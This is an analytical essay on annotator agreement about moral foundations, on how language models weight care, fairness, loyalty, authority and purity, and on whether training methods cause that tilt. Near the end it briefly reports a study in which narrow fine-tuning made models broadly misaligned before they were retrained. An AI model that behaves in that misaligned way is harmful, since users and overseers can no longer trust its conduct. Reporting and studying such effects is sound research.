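Purity is the rarest of the five foundations in the corpus. Annotators marked it, as virtue or vice, in 9% of their annotations, compared with 20% for care. Rarity affects kappa and alpha because both subtract the agreement expected by chance, which is very high when a label is rare. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures for language data, discusses this kind of imbalance as a factor in choosing a measure.

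Suppose that two annotators each read 1,000 tweets about one foundation and 1,000 about another. They are equally good at both tasks. Each of them catches 80% of the tweets that really express the foundation and wrongly marks 5% of the rest, and their mistakes are independent. The only difference is that 200 tweets in the first set express the foundation and 50 in the second set do. Kappa is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

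| | Common foundation | Rare foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets that really express it | 200 | 50 |
| Tweets that both annotators mark | 130 | 34 |
| Tweets that neither annotator marks | 730 | 859 |
| Observed agreement | 86% | 89% |
| Chance agreement | 68% | 84% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The annotators gave the same answer slightly more often for the rare foundation, but kappa was about 40% lower. Krippendorff's alpha would be lower in the same way.

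Hoover and colleagues were aware of the problem and also reported an adjusted kappa, which for a yes-or-no label is simply twice the observed agreement minus 1. In the example it would be 0.72 for the common foundation and 0.79 for the rare one, so the ranking reverses. Much the same happens in the real corpus. The next table averages their figures over the seven topics and over virtue and vice. (Their published column for the whole corpus repeats the Hurricane Sandy figures, so it is probably a mistake.)

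| Foundation | Average kappa | Average adjusted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Fairness | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Loyalty | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Authority | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Purity | 0.20 | 0.86 |

Purity has the lowest agreement by ordinary kappa and the highest by the adjusted measure. The adjusted figure isn't good evidence that people agree about purity, because it mostly reflects the many tweets in which no annotator saw any. Ordinary kappa would be lower for purity than for care even if annotators were equally skilled at labelling both, so the gap isn't good evidence that they disagree more about purity.

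Individual topics help separate rarity from real disagreement, because the common labels differ between topics. Among the #MeToo tweets, degradation (941 tweets) and subversion (874) were the most common moral labels, while harm had 433. Kappa was 0.35 for harm, 0.28 for degradation and 0.17 for subversion. Rarity would predict lower agreement about harm, so on this topic annotators did find the binding foundations harder to agree on.

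In the Black Lives Matter tweets, annotators agreed more about authority and loyalty than about harm. Harm was the most common label, with 1,037 tweets and a kappa of 0.39. Authority and subversion had only about 300 tweets each, but their kappas were 0.54 and 0.53. Loyalty had a kappa of 0.64, the highest for any moral label in the corpus.

So agreement about authority and loyalty depends heavily on the topic, while agreement about purity is consistently low. Neither purity nor degradation had a kappa above 0.28 on any of the seven topics, whereas every other foundation exceeded 0.4 on at least one. Their rarity explains part of this, but the #MeToo result suggests that it doesn't explain all of it.

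### What the annotators were asked to do

The people who labelled the tweets were unrepresentative of the public. Hoover and colleagues describe 13 annotators, all undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California (the data that Ren and colleagues used has 23 annotators). Ten of the 13 leaned liberal, two leaned conservative and one was moderate. On a scale from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 3.55 for fairness, but 1.96 for authority, 1.86 for loyalty and 1.46 for purity.

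People who give purity so little weight may be less practised at noticing it in other people's writing. If so, a more religious group of annotators might agree more about which tweets express it. These 13 annotators are too few, and mostly too similar in their politics, to test this.

The annotators also attended repeated training sessions on the five foundations. In the early stages, they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed their labels. Training like this usually raises agreement, because people learn the same rules for borderline cases. The researchers did tell the annotators not to adopt shortcuts that would make them match each other at the expense of their own judgment. Still, an agreement score from this group depends partly on how the researchers ran the training, so it isn't directly comparable with a score from online workers who have read a page of instructions.

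More importantly, these scores measure agreement about which foundation applies, and annotators who disagree about that may still agree that an act was wrong. The low agreement about purity in the Twitter corpus would matter directly for a model that learns to classify moral language, but it is only indirect evidence about a model that learns to judge acts.

### Images give a different ranking

In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) trained a model to recognise moral content in pictures and captions. To check their software's labels, they asked 12 people to label 200 images, three people for each batch of 50. They left out one person whose answers hardly varied. The table shows how much the other 11 agreed. "Consensus" is the share of images on which the annotators reached a consensus.

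| Foundation | Krippendorff's alpha | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.417 ± 0.029 | 85.1% |
| Purity | 0.397 ± 0.190 | 93.8% |
| Loyalty | 0.293 ± 0.041 | 88.4% |
| Authority | 0.217 ± 0.137 | 83.7% |
| Fairness | 0.184 ± 0.145 | 94.6% |

Care ranks highest, as the hypothesis predicts, but purity is almost level with it and fairness ranks last. The margins of error are wide enough that purity's lead over fairness could be due to chance in this small sample. Fairness also has the lowest alpha but the highest consensus, as would be expected if few of the images involved fairness. The rare-label problem that affects purity in the tweets may affect fairness here.

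Condez and colleagues suggest that care is nearly universal, while fairness and authority vary more between cultures. That doesn't explain the result for purity, which varied more between countries than any other foundation in the 19-nation survey. A simpler explanation is that a photograph can show filth and decay, while fairness usually depends on facts it can't show, such as who earned what or who was next in the queue.

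Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring verdict agreement in *Just a strange pic*. They showed 1,000 AI-generated images, with the prompts that produced them, to 637 annotators, who rated how harmful each image was and could add a comment. The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify the foundations expressed in the 5,372 comments. Annotators agreed slightly less on images whose comments expressed care or purity. Comments expressing equality, proportionality, loyalty or authority had no significant link to agreement.

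The effect was small (a coefficient of 0.04 for both care and purity), and comments show only part of what annotators were thinking. A third of them never wrote one. Some foundations also came up so seldom that the study couldn't have detected much, and the analysis of the prompts found none that evoked proportionality. But where there was a difference, both care (the most widely endorsed foundation) and purity (the least evenly endorsed) were associated with more disagreement.

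The same study suggests that judgments about purity can enter a dataset under another label. Annotators were asked about harm, and the software detected no moral language in their instructions. Yet comments expressing purity were associated with higher harm ratings, slightly more strongly than comments expressing care (coefficients of 0.85 and 0.79). Many of these purity comments were about nudity. A developer who collected such ratings would have a "harm" dataset that also contained many judgments about sexual decency, and checking its topic labels wouldn't reveal them.

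### Removing the tweets that annotators dispute

Some researchers have applied a kind of agreement filter to the foundation labels. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, scored each text by the entropy of its labels,

−Σ P log P,

where P is the share of all the labels on the text that went to a given foundation. If every annotator chooses the same single label, the entropy is 0, and it rises as the labels spread out. They removed the texts with the highest entropy, trained a classifier on what was left, and compared it with a classifier trained after removing the same number of texts at random.

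They tried this on three collections:

- On the Twitter corpus, the filter improved the classifier.
- On a Reddit corpus of 16,123 comments, each labelled by at least three of five trained annotators, it helped only a little.
- On a news corpus, it didn't help. Each annotator there had highlighted passages for one assigned foundation, so many passages had a single label and an entropy of zero simply because nobody else had marked them.

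The improvement on Twitter may not mean that the classifier became better at recognising moral language. Mokhberian and colleagues filtered the data before dividing it into training and test sets, so the test set also lost its hardest tweets. The classifier may have scored higher just because the test was easier. Random removal is a fair control for the amount of training data, but it doesn't control for this effect because it leaves the test as hard as before.

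They didn't report how many tweets the filter removed for each foundation, which is the most important figure for the hypothesis. They plotted the entropy scores, and few of the tweets labelled purity or degradation had an entropy of zero, which means that all annotators agreed. Tweets with no moral content had the highest concentration of zeros. A filter that kept only unanimous tweets would therefore remove most of the purity tweets and keep many of the non-moral ones. A filter that removed only the most disputed tweets might affect the categories more evenly, because a category with few unanimous tweets doesn't necessarily have many extremely disputed ones.

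Entropy is also a flawed measure of disagreement when annotators can choose several labels. If four annotators all mark a tweet as both harm and cheating, they agree perfectly, but the entropy is 0.69 because the labels are split evenly. If three mark a tweet only as harm and one marks it only as purity, they disagree, but the entropy is lower, at 0.56. The filter would remove the first tweet before the second, so it tends to discard tweets that raise several moral concerns, even when annotators agree.

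The researchers' examples show how different the discarded tweets can be. One describes the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man, after Baltimore police arrested him, and involves several foundations. Another is the slogan "no justice, no peace", which somebody had labelled as degradation, apparently by mistake. In a third, the writer is delighted that six officers have been arrested, and the researchers say the labels depend on whether the annotator supports the police. A developer might reasonably want to remove the slogan's bad label, but the disagreement over the last tweet is political.

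Mokhberian and colleagues also tried removing single labels instead of whole texts. They discarded a label if the text was unlike other texts with that label and more like texts with a different one. This improved the classifier on all three collections, although they again filtered the test sets. This method can correct a slip like the one with the slogan, but it would also delete an unusual reading that an annotator sincerely held. They acknowledge this risk and suggest adjusting the removals so that they don't fall mainly on particular groups of people.

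### Annotators' own values affect their verdicts

Unlike these studies, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) compared people's verdicts with their answers to a moral questionnaire. Its 4,309 participants, from 21 countries in eight regions, each rated 40 online comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", then filled in the six-foundation questionnaire from the 19-nation survey. Each of the 4,554 comments received ratings from at least three people in every region.

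*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper by the same team, reports the link with moral values. The team found that ratings differed between regions even after accounting for gender, age and socio-economic status. The differences remained whether or not participants had received a definition of offensive language, so they probably don't come from people using the word "offensive" differently.

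They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups is explained by another variable. If people in two regions rate insults differently partly because they value purity differently, the regional gap should shrink once the analysis adjusts for purity scores. Moral values explained a significant part of the regional differences, and care and purity stood out among the six foundations.

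A person's own moral values also mattered more than the typical values of their country. This fits the 1993 interviews, in which students and poorer adults in one part of Philadelphia differed more from each other than the cities did. A developer who hires annotators from many countries, but only secular graduates in each, could get much less moral variety than the mix of countries suggests.

There are reasons to be careful with the purity result. The questionnaire's purity items work differently in different countries, so part of the apparent effect might come from how people read the statements. Participants also answered the questionnaire after rating 40 comments, many of them unpleasant, which could have influenced their answers. Offensiveness also isn't quite the same as wrongness, since a person can find a joke offensive without thinking it was immoral to tell.

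This dataset also has more disagreement than ordinary data, because Davani and colleagues selected for it. They drew half of the comments from those on which earlier annotators had tended to disagree. Another 40% mention groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion.

Even in a study designed to preserve disagreement, the researchers filtered participants and answers before measuring it. They showed each participant five control comments that they considered undeniably inoffensive, and removed anyone who failed even one of these checks. They also dropped the answers of people who said they didn't understand a comment. Those made up about 6% of answers in North America, Western Europe and Oceania, but only 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China and Japan. The percentages are small, but they show that a routine quality check can remove a larger share of answers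 from some groups than from others.

The result for care is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. People widely endorse care, but they still differ enough in how much they value it to affect what they find offensive. A filter applied to these ratings would probably remove some comments because raters differ in how much they value purity, and others because they differ in how strongly they react to cruelty.

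## Do trained models put care and fairness first, and did selection by agreement cause it?

Language models usually rate cruelty and cheating as worse than disloyalty, and on questionnaires most of them score higher on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity. Purity scores vary more, from far below care in some models to about as high as fairness in others. But all of these models went through several kinds of training, and nobody has shown that selecting data by agreement caused the pattern.

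### Twenty-one models against American ratings

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Each model rated how wrong an act was, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

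Kirgis subtracted the average American rating of each vignette from the model's rating, then averaged the differences within each foundation. This deals with a problem in several other studies. If the care vignettes describe worse acts than the loyalty vignettes, people's ratings reflect that too, so the subtraction removes that difference.

On average, the models judged violations of care and fairness more severely than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. The largest gap was for loyalty. The models were also stricter about liberty, which was added to the theory later and covers domineering behaviour, such as a man telling his fiancée to switch to his political party. But they still ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did, so their morality was tilted towards care and fairness but not wholly different from people's.

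The models also differed by developer. OpenAI's rated disloyalty especially leniently, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the American ratings. For almost every developer, the larger, more capable models were further from people's ratings than the smaller ones, with less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty. The models' written explanations partly matched their ratings. xAI's models used the language of care and fairness less often than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

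Kirgis's claim that the American sample is nationally representative is doubtful, because the ratings appear to come from the sample of 18- to 40-year-olds that Blumenau and Lauderdale considered unrepresentative. If older Americans care more about loyalty, authority and purity, a more representative sample would widen the gap. The paper is also inconsistent about how much data it used, since an appendix mentions 16 sets of responses and 100 questions. Kirgis describes the findings as preliminary.

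### What the 2026 studies found

Other researchers have since found the same tilt with some methods but not others. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues gave six chatbots 90 of the vignettes, five times each. All six rated violations of the individualizing foundations worse than violations of the binding ones. On the same 0-to-4 scale, the difference ranged from 0.53 for Grok 3 to 0.93 for Claude.

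These figures have no human comparison, and people also judge the loyalty and authority vignettes to be milder than the rest. The binding average also hides differences between loyalty, authority and purity. Across the six chatbots, loyalty violations averaged 1.50 and fairness violations 2.86, but Mistral's model rated purity violations at 2.74 and fairness violations at 2.75. For that model, the gap came from loyalty and authority, not purity.

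Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, seem at first to contradict all this. In May 2026 they tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 229 good and bad acts. Each time, a model read about two people, each described by one act, and chose the morally better person. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which the chance that act i beats act j is

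1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

Authority had the highest average rating in eight of the ten models and loyalty in the other two, while purity came last in all of them. The averages were 1,019 for authority, 994 for care and 972 for purity. These gaps are small, since an act rated 1,019 would beat one rated 994 about 54% of the time.

However, a model can rate authority highly without giving it much moral weight. The rating averages virtues and wrongs together, so a foundation scores higher if its virtuous acts are rated as impressive, but also if its violations are rated as trivial. A model that treated disobedience as a minor wrong would therefore rank authority higher.

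The ranking also depends heavily on the choice of acts. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated it from 20 acts, one per foundation at each of four levels from extreme wrong to extreme virtue, care came first in every model and authority dropped to nearly last. Care's lead is unsurprising in this smaller set, where the worst authority act is a member of the clergy sexually abusing children for years and the worst care act is someone throwing a cat across the room.

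Questionnaires show a more familiar pattern. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave the 30-item moral foundations questionnaire to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in English and Chinese. The models generally scored higher on fairness and harm than on purity, authority and loyalty, although DeepSeek-V3.2 scored relatively high on authority and purity. Asking in Chinese tended to raise scores for loyalty, authority and purity and lower them for fairness. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also found that scores changed with the language of the questions, with care relatively high in most languages and the other foundations varying much more.

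*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compares models with 1,282 Norwegians who answered the same questionnaire. Scores for each foundation run from 6 to 36. The Norwegians averaged about 27 for care and fairness and between 20 and 22 for loyalty, authority and purity. Google's small Gemma 4 model scored about 33 for both care and fairness and stayed close to the Norwegians on the rest, so it showed the same pattern as people, but more strongly. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 26.7 for purity, compared with 20.0 among the Norwegians. Both models are much smaller than the ones most people use, but they show that a model can score high for care without scoring low for purity.

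### Do questionnaires measure anything in a model?

The same Norwegian study gives a good reason to distrust averages. Andersen and Dichas used two control items with obvious answers to check whether their six models were responding to the content of the questions, and three models failed. Some of the failing models had average scores close to the human ones because they gave similar middling answers to everything. Qwen3-8B passed the check 99% of the time when 1 was the low end of the scale, but only 30% of the time when the researchers reversed the labels, so it seems to have chosen answers more by their digit than by their meaning.

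In the tests by Shao and colleagues, models also gave no valid answer to 27% of the loyalty items and 22% of the purity items, even after repeated attempts. One loyalty item is about pride in one's country's history, and a model has no country. A low or unstable loyalty score may therefore reflect questions that make little sense for a model. DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored unusually high on authority and purity, failed to answer 38% of the items across all seven questionnaires in the study.

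Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared questionnaire scores with what models do. They gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and moral foundations. Rewording the questions made little difference for most models, but reversing the order of the answer options changed many of their answers. For the moral foundations, the researchers also asked the models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager. GPT-4o then judged how far the advice upheld each foundation, so advice not to defy a boss would count towards authority.

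If the questionnaire worked, models that scored higher on a foundation would also give advice that upheld it more. Across the three tests, the correlations between scores and behaviour were either weakly positive or negative. For racism, models with better questionnaire scores tended to give *more* biased housing recommendations. The scores did correlate with each other as theory predicts (sexism with racism at 0.47, for instance), so a test can meet that standard and still predict behaviour poorly.

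This is a serious problem for claims about individual models, but the result has limits. One model couldn't follow the instructions for the practical tasks, which left 16. With 16 models, a rank correlation can easily fall anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5 when the true value is zero, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. The result also concerns differences between models, whereas the hypothesis is about what they have in common. If every model's advice put care first, the general claim would be true even if the models' exact order on care were mostly noise.

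Vignettes avoid some of these difficulties because the model judges particular acts, which is closer to what users want from an assistant. But its answers are still numbers on a scale, and they aren't always stable. Oliver and colleagues measured how well a model's ratings matched across repeated runs, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.60 for purity but only 0.05 for loyalty, so its loyalty ratings hardly distinguished one act from another.

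Existing tests support the claim that models *rate* care and fairness violations as relatively serious, but they don't establish that a model will neglect loyalty when asked for advice about a family quarrel.

### Six possible causes

If the tilt is real, an agreement filter could have produced it, but so could several other parts of a model's training. The table gives, for each possible cause, a prediction that would help distinguish it from the others.

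| Possible cause | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Agreement filter | The same raters' votes produce different models depending on whether the builder removes disputed examples |
| Pretraining text | The tilt is already present in the base model, which has learned only from ordinary text |
| Rater pool | New raters produce a different model, even if each example has a single rater and the builder removes nothing |
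| Written instructions to raters | The same raters produce a different model under new guidelines, mainly on topics that the guidelines mention |
| Safety training against harmful output | The tilt grows when this training starts, along with refusals of dangerous requests |
| Published value documents | Rewriting the document changes the model, and developers' models differ where their documents do |

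Several of these can operate together. A developer might write guidelines that stress harm, hire people who find them sensible, and then discard the answers those people disagree on. The final model would reflect all three choices.

### How today's assistants learn their values

The filter can explain much only if assistants learn their values from filtered votes, and the laboratories' publications suggest that this is a small part of training. An assistant first learns from an enormous amount of text. The classic next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to score answers in agreement with these comparisons, using the same formula as the well-being part of ETHICS. The assistant then learns to produce answers that score highly.

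OpenAI's 2022 account of InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that the company used about 40 contractors as raters. To save money, it usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so those judgments couldn't be filtered by agreement between raters. However, OpenAI selected its contractors partly by how often their judgments matched those of its own researchers, which can narrow a rater pool before any filtering.

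Since then, developers have replaced some of the human judgments with written principles and feedback from AI. In Anthropic's 2022 method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. A model also judges which of two answers is less harmful, although people still judged helpfulness in the original version. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, and said that Claude uses it to write training material and rank possible answers. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. In its deliberative alignment method, models learn the text of its safety policies and another model grades the results.

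These documents don't give the proportions. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, point out that even companies with a reputation for openness, such as Meta and DeepSeek, keep their training data secret. Filtered votes could also enter training indirectly. A model that grades answers may have learned what counts as harm partly from people, and a developer might choose between versions of a model by their scores on a filtered test. Still, nothing public suggests that a leading assistant gets its moral outlook mainly from a dataset like ETHICS.

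Human feedback can also erase minority views without any filter. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The scoring model fits their comparisons best when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.7, which puts the two scores about 0.85 apart. The assistant then learns to favour high scores, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. In the standard version of the method, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of A over B by

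exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

If the assistant used to give both answers equally often and β is 0.2, the odds of it giving A become about 69 to 1. It then gives A about 99% of the time, though seven in ten raters preferred A. A developer who kept every disputed comparison could still end up with a model that almost never expresses the less popular view.

### Which causes fit the results?

Comparing a base model with its tuned version separates the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for seven pairs of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed vignettes about one foundation, such as purity, and subtracted its average activity on vignettes about other things. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that represents that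 foundation. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about purity lay further along the purity direction than posts with no moral content.

In all seven base models, the method could tell all five foundations apart from ordinary social norms. Authority was the most distinct and loyalty the least. So the models learned from ordinary text to recognise loyalty, authority and purity, before training involved any raters or written principles. An agreement filter applied later can't explain why a model has or lacks a concept of purity.

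Later training affected each model family differently. Care became more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B, purity became more distinct in Mistral-7B, and all five foundations became less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. If safety training had one standard effect, such as making care stand out, the three models should have changed in more similar ways. But Yu and colleagues measured how well models distinguish the foundations, not how much weight they give them. A historian of religion can recognise blasphemy without objecting to it. Comparing verdicts or advice before and after this training would test the cause better, but base models are hard to question because they tend to continue a text instead of answering it.

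*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more evidence that models have learned about moral concerns they don't normally put first. Three models answered moral questions as people from different cultures. Their answers varied little between cultures on the individualizing foundations and more clearly on the binding ones. If a model can produce the moral views of a more traditional society on request, its usual low score for purity probably isn't due to a lack of examples.

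The results for Chinese models are hard to explain by the rater pool alone. Haslett and colleagues gave the newer six-foundation questionnaire to ten Chinese and ten American models, and compared their answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people. All 20 models answered more like the Americans, even though Chinese companies presumably use mostly Chinese raters and the Chinese government requires their models to embody socialist values. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was from China, moved the answers only slightly closer to those of the Chinese participants.

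Care accounted for much of this. The American participants and the models rated it above every other foundation, while the Chinese participants gave it average ratings. Haslett and colleagues suggest two causes but could test neither. About half of internet text is in English, and developers everywhere train their models to be harmless, which is close to what the care items measure. They also mention OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models. If such training is common, one company's raters or guidelines could influence models around the world, so the similarity doesn't entirely rule out the rater pool as a cause.

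The gaps Kirgis found fit the filter rather badly. A filter should have its biggest effect on the foundation that divides raters most. The evidence from annotators suggested that this was purity, if anything, but the largest gap was for loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately train for. The employee who jokes about his company's bad year is disloyal, but he may well be telling the truth. We would expect models to judge him leniently whether developers trained for honesty through written principles or through guidelines for raters.

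The direction of the purity gap also counts against selection by agreement as the cause. In the worked example, filtering made the purity labels stricter, so a model trained on them should be strict about purity, but the models in Kirgis's study were more lenient than people. We would expect this leniency if most of the raters were secular, or if the guidelines told them not to condemn harmless private behaviour.

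Some evidence supports safety training as a cause. Models that judged care violations harshly also tended to judge purity and authority violations harshly, while care and fairness were not strongly linked. Kirgis thinks this is because developers worry about toxic output of every kind. If some models just gave higher numbers for everything, care and fairness should have been strongly linked too.

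The finding that larger models are further from people is weak evidence about the cause. Larger models have usually been trained on more text, but they are also often newer, and their developers may have put more effort into later training.

### The experiment that would isolate the filter

A proper test would start with one base model and one set of votes. Researchers would collect scenarios about every foundation, including disputed ones, and have a large and varied group of people judge them. They would then train copies of the model on different versions of the same data. With the 2,000 scenarios from the worked example, half about harm and half about purity, the versions could look like this:

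| Training set | Harm scenarios | Purity scenarios | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with majority labels | 1,000 | 1,000 | Starting point |
| At least four of five raters agree | 977 | 559 | Agreement filter |
| Same total, removed at random | about 768 | about 768 | Controls for the amount of data |
| Filtered, with each purity scenario counted 1.75 times | 977 | 559 | Restores the balance between topics |

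The difference between the model trained on filtered data and the one trained on randomly reduced data would be the effect of the filter. If restoring the balance removed that difference, the cause would be the smaller number of purity scenarios; otherwise, it would be *which* scenarios survived. Repeating the experiment with a second group of raters would show how much the choice of raters matters compared with the filter. The researchers would also need to train several models on each version of the data, because models trained on identical data can differ by chance.

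Severity ratings would measure the outcome poorly. Because the filtered purity labels are stricter, the filtered model might rate purity violations as more severe but still favour care whenever the two conflict. The test should therefore include dilemmas that set one foundation against another, such as whether to report a brother who has hurt someone, and requests for advice in ordinary language. It should also include disputed scenarios that no copy was trained on, to check whether a model assigns 95% confidence to verdicts on which people are evenly split.

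Nobody seems to have published this experiment, though some studies have done parts of it. Mokhberian and colleagues compared filtered tweets with a randomly reduced set, but they trained their classifiers to identify the moral foundation in a text, not to judge conduct. Ren and colleagues also worked on identifying foundations, and kept each annotator's labels separate. Their model works well only when it is told whose judgment to predict, and does poorly at predicting the combined label. They had no access to the annotators' politics or moral values, so they couldn't check whether the differences the model learned were moral ones.

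*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) measured moral foundations before and after retraining the same models. The researchers trained models on narrow sets of trivia or code examples that cause much wider misbehaviour, then trained them back. After the trivia training, the models' answers often moved towards the opposite pole of a foundation. The code training had weaker and inconsistent effects, which the researchers blame partly on ambiguous questions. A fairly small amount of later training can evidently change how a model answers moral questions, even when the examples aren't about morality, so it is plausible that training on filtered moral verdicts could too. But the study didn't test this, because none of the models were trained on raters' votes.

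## Is a morality centred on harm and fairness a liberal one?

Americans use "liberal" for a bundle of economic and social positions, so a model that puts care and fairness first might look liberal without holding all of them. According to PsyPost's *The political realignment of America*, liberals generally want more active government in welfare and economic regulation, and stronger minority and reproductive rights. Conservatives generally want lower taxes, less government and traditional social values. The economic and social positions don't have to go together. For example, a libertarian may want both low taxes and legal drugs, and a devout trade unionist may want neither.

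So a "liberal lean" in a model could mean at least three things:

- The model is permissive about private conduct, such as sex, marriage and drug use.
- It takes the left's side on economic questions, such as tax and welfare.
- It favours one party, for example by judging that party's politicians more kindly.

The evidence that a morality centred on harm and fairness is liberal is strongest for permissiveness about private conduct. Much of it comes from research on why public opinion on issues such as gay rights has become more liberal over several decades.

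### How harm and fairness arguments could move public opinion

Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues in Sweden explain the trend with what they call moral argument theory. It starts from the survey finding that liberals care mainly about harm and fairness while conservatives give weight to all the foundations. The explanation then goes as follows:

1. People hear each other's moral arguments, and once in a while an argument changes somebody's mind.
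2. Arguments from harm and fairness can move anyone. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity mainly move conservatives.
3. Only some kinds of argument suit a given opinion. Supporters of same-sex marriage can appeal to equal rights, while opponents mostly appeal to tradition or purity.
4. Liberals therefore switch *to* the opinion that harm and fairness support more often than they switch away from it. As that opinion becomes more common, conservatives hear people defend it more often, and some of them switch too.

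The opinion that harm and fairness support better has what the researchers call the argument advantage.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set this out as a mathematical model. A share q of the population is liberal. In each round, a person has a small chance d of hearing an argument for somebody else's opinion. If the two disagree, the listener switches with probability s. The exception is a liberal who already holds the advantaged opinion, who gives it up with the lower probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the advantage. Let l be the share of liberals who hold the advantaged opinion and p the share of the whole population who do. Adding up the model's equations for liberals and conservatives gives the growth of p in one round:

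d · s · q · a · l · (1 − p).

This is the share of the population who would have abandoned the opinion if binding arguments worked on liberals as well as they work on conservatives. In the model, the opinion spreads because liberals don't leave it. It spreads at a speed proportional to the number of liberals, so without them it wouldn't spread. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues argue in *Trends in public opinion explained by the moral psychology* that this is why conservatives often feel that society's morals are moving away from them.

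Taken literally, the model also implies that everyone ends up agreeing, because p grows until it reaches 1. The model allows a lasting 60–40 split only if neither side has an advantage, so it probably predicts the direction of change better than where the change stops.

### Forty-four years of American polls

To test the theory, the researchers had to measure argument advantage without using the trends they wanted to explain. They asked people for their opinion on an issue, then had them tick which arguments could support that opinion and which someone on the other side might use. The argument advantage is the share of people who tick an argument for one opinion minus the share who tick it for the opposite opinion, averaged over the harm and fairness arguments. It runs from −1 to 1.

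This only works if liberals and conservatives agree about which arguments go with which opinions. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, with 568 Americans and 98 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running poll. Agreement between liberals and conservatives was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Two random halves of the same sample would have scored about 0.94, so the two groups apparently agree about what each side's arguments are, even on issues that divide them, such as gay marriage.

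In 2019 Strimling and colleagues compared argument advantages with 44 years of American polling. They predicted with high accuracy that opinions with better harm and fairness arguments would be more popular among liberals, would gain support over time among both liberals and conservatives, and would gain it faster the larger the advantage. The study covered 74 issues, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. Support for gay rights grew quickly, but opinion moved more slowly on euthanasia and on banning pornography, where both sides have strong arguments. Nautilus quotes the researchers as also calling abortion, affirmative action and suicide less clear-cut. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, a later test on 35 policies, found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in support.

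Explaining past trends is easier than forecasting new ones, so the team also published predictions before the next round of the survey came out. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) got the direction right for 68% of 60 opinions, where guessing would get 50%. Their predictions explained only 13% of the variation in how much opinions changed. Leaving out 14 opinions connected to the George Floyd protests and the attack on the Capitol raised these figures to 76% and 39%, but the team chose that exclusion after seeing the results. The pandemic had also forced the survey to switch from interviews to a web form, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The theory seems to have some predictive power, though not a large amount over three years.

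### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

Strimling and colleagues (2025) extended the test to other countries. They measured argument advantage with 965 people in the United States and Greece, and took opinion trends from international surveys going back to the 1980s. In their preregistered analyses, the correlation between argument advantage and opinion change was 0.87 for 10 issues in 50 societies and 0.54 for 15 issues in 14 societies. Across the full data, which covered 33 issues in 94 societies, it was 0.63.

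The table shows some of the issues. The last column gives the factor by which the odds of agreeing (the share who agree divided by the share who don't) changed over ten years. A factor above 1 means that support grew.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in odds over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | × 1.90 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | × 1.43 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | × 1.27 |
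| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | × 0.78 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | × 0.68 |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | × 0.79 |

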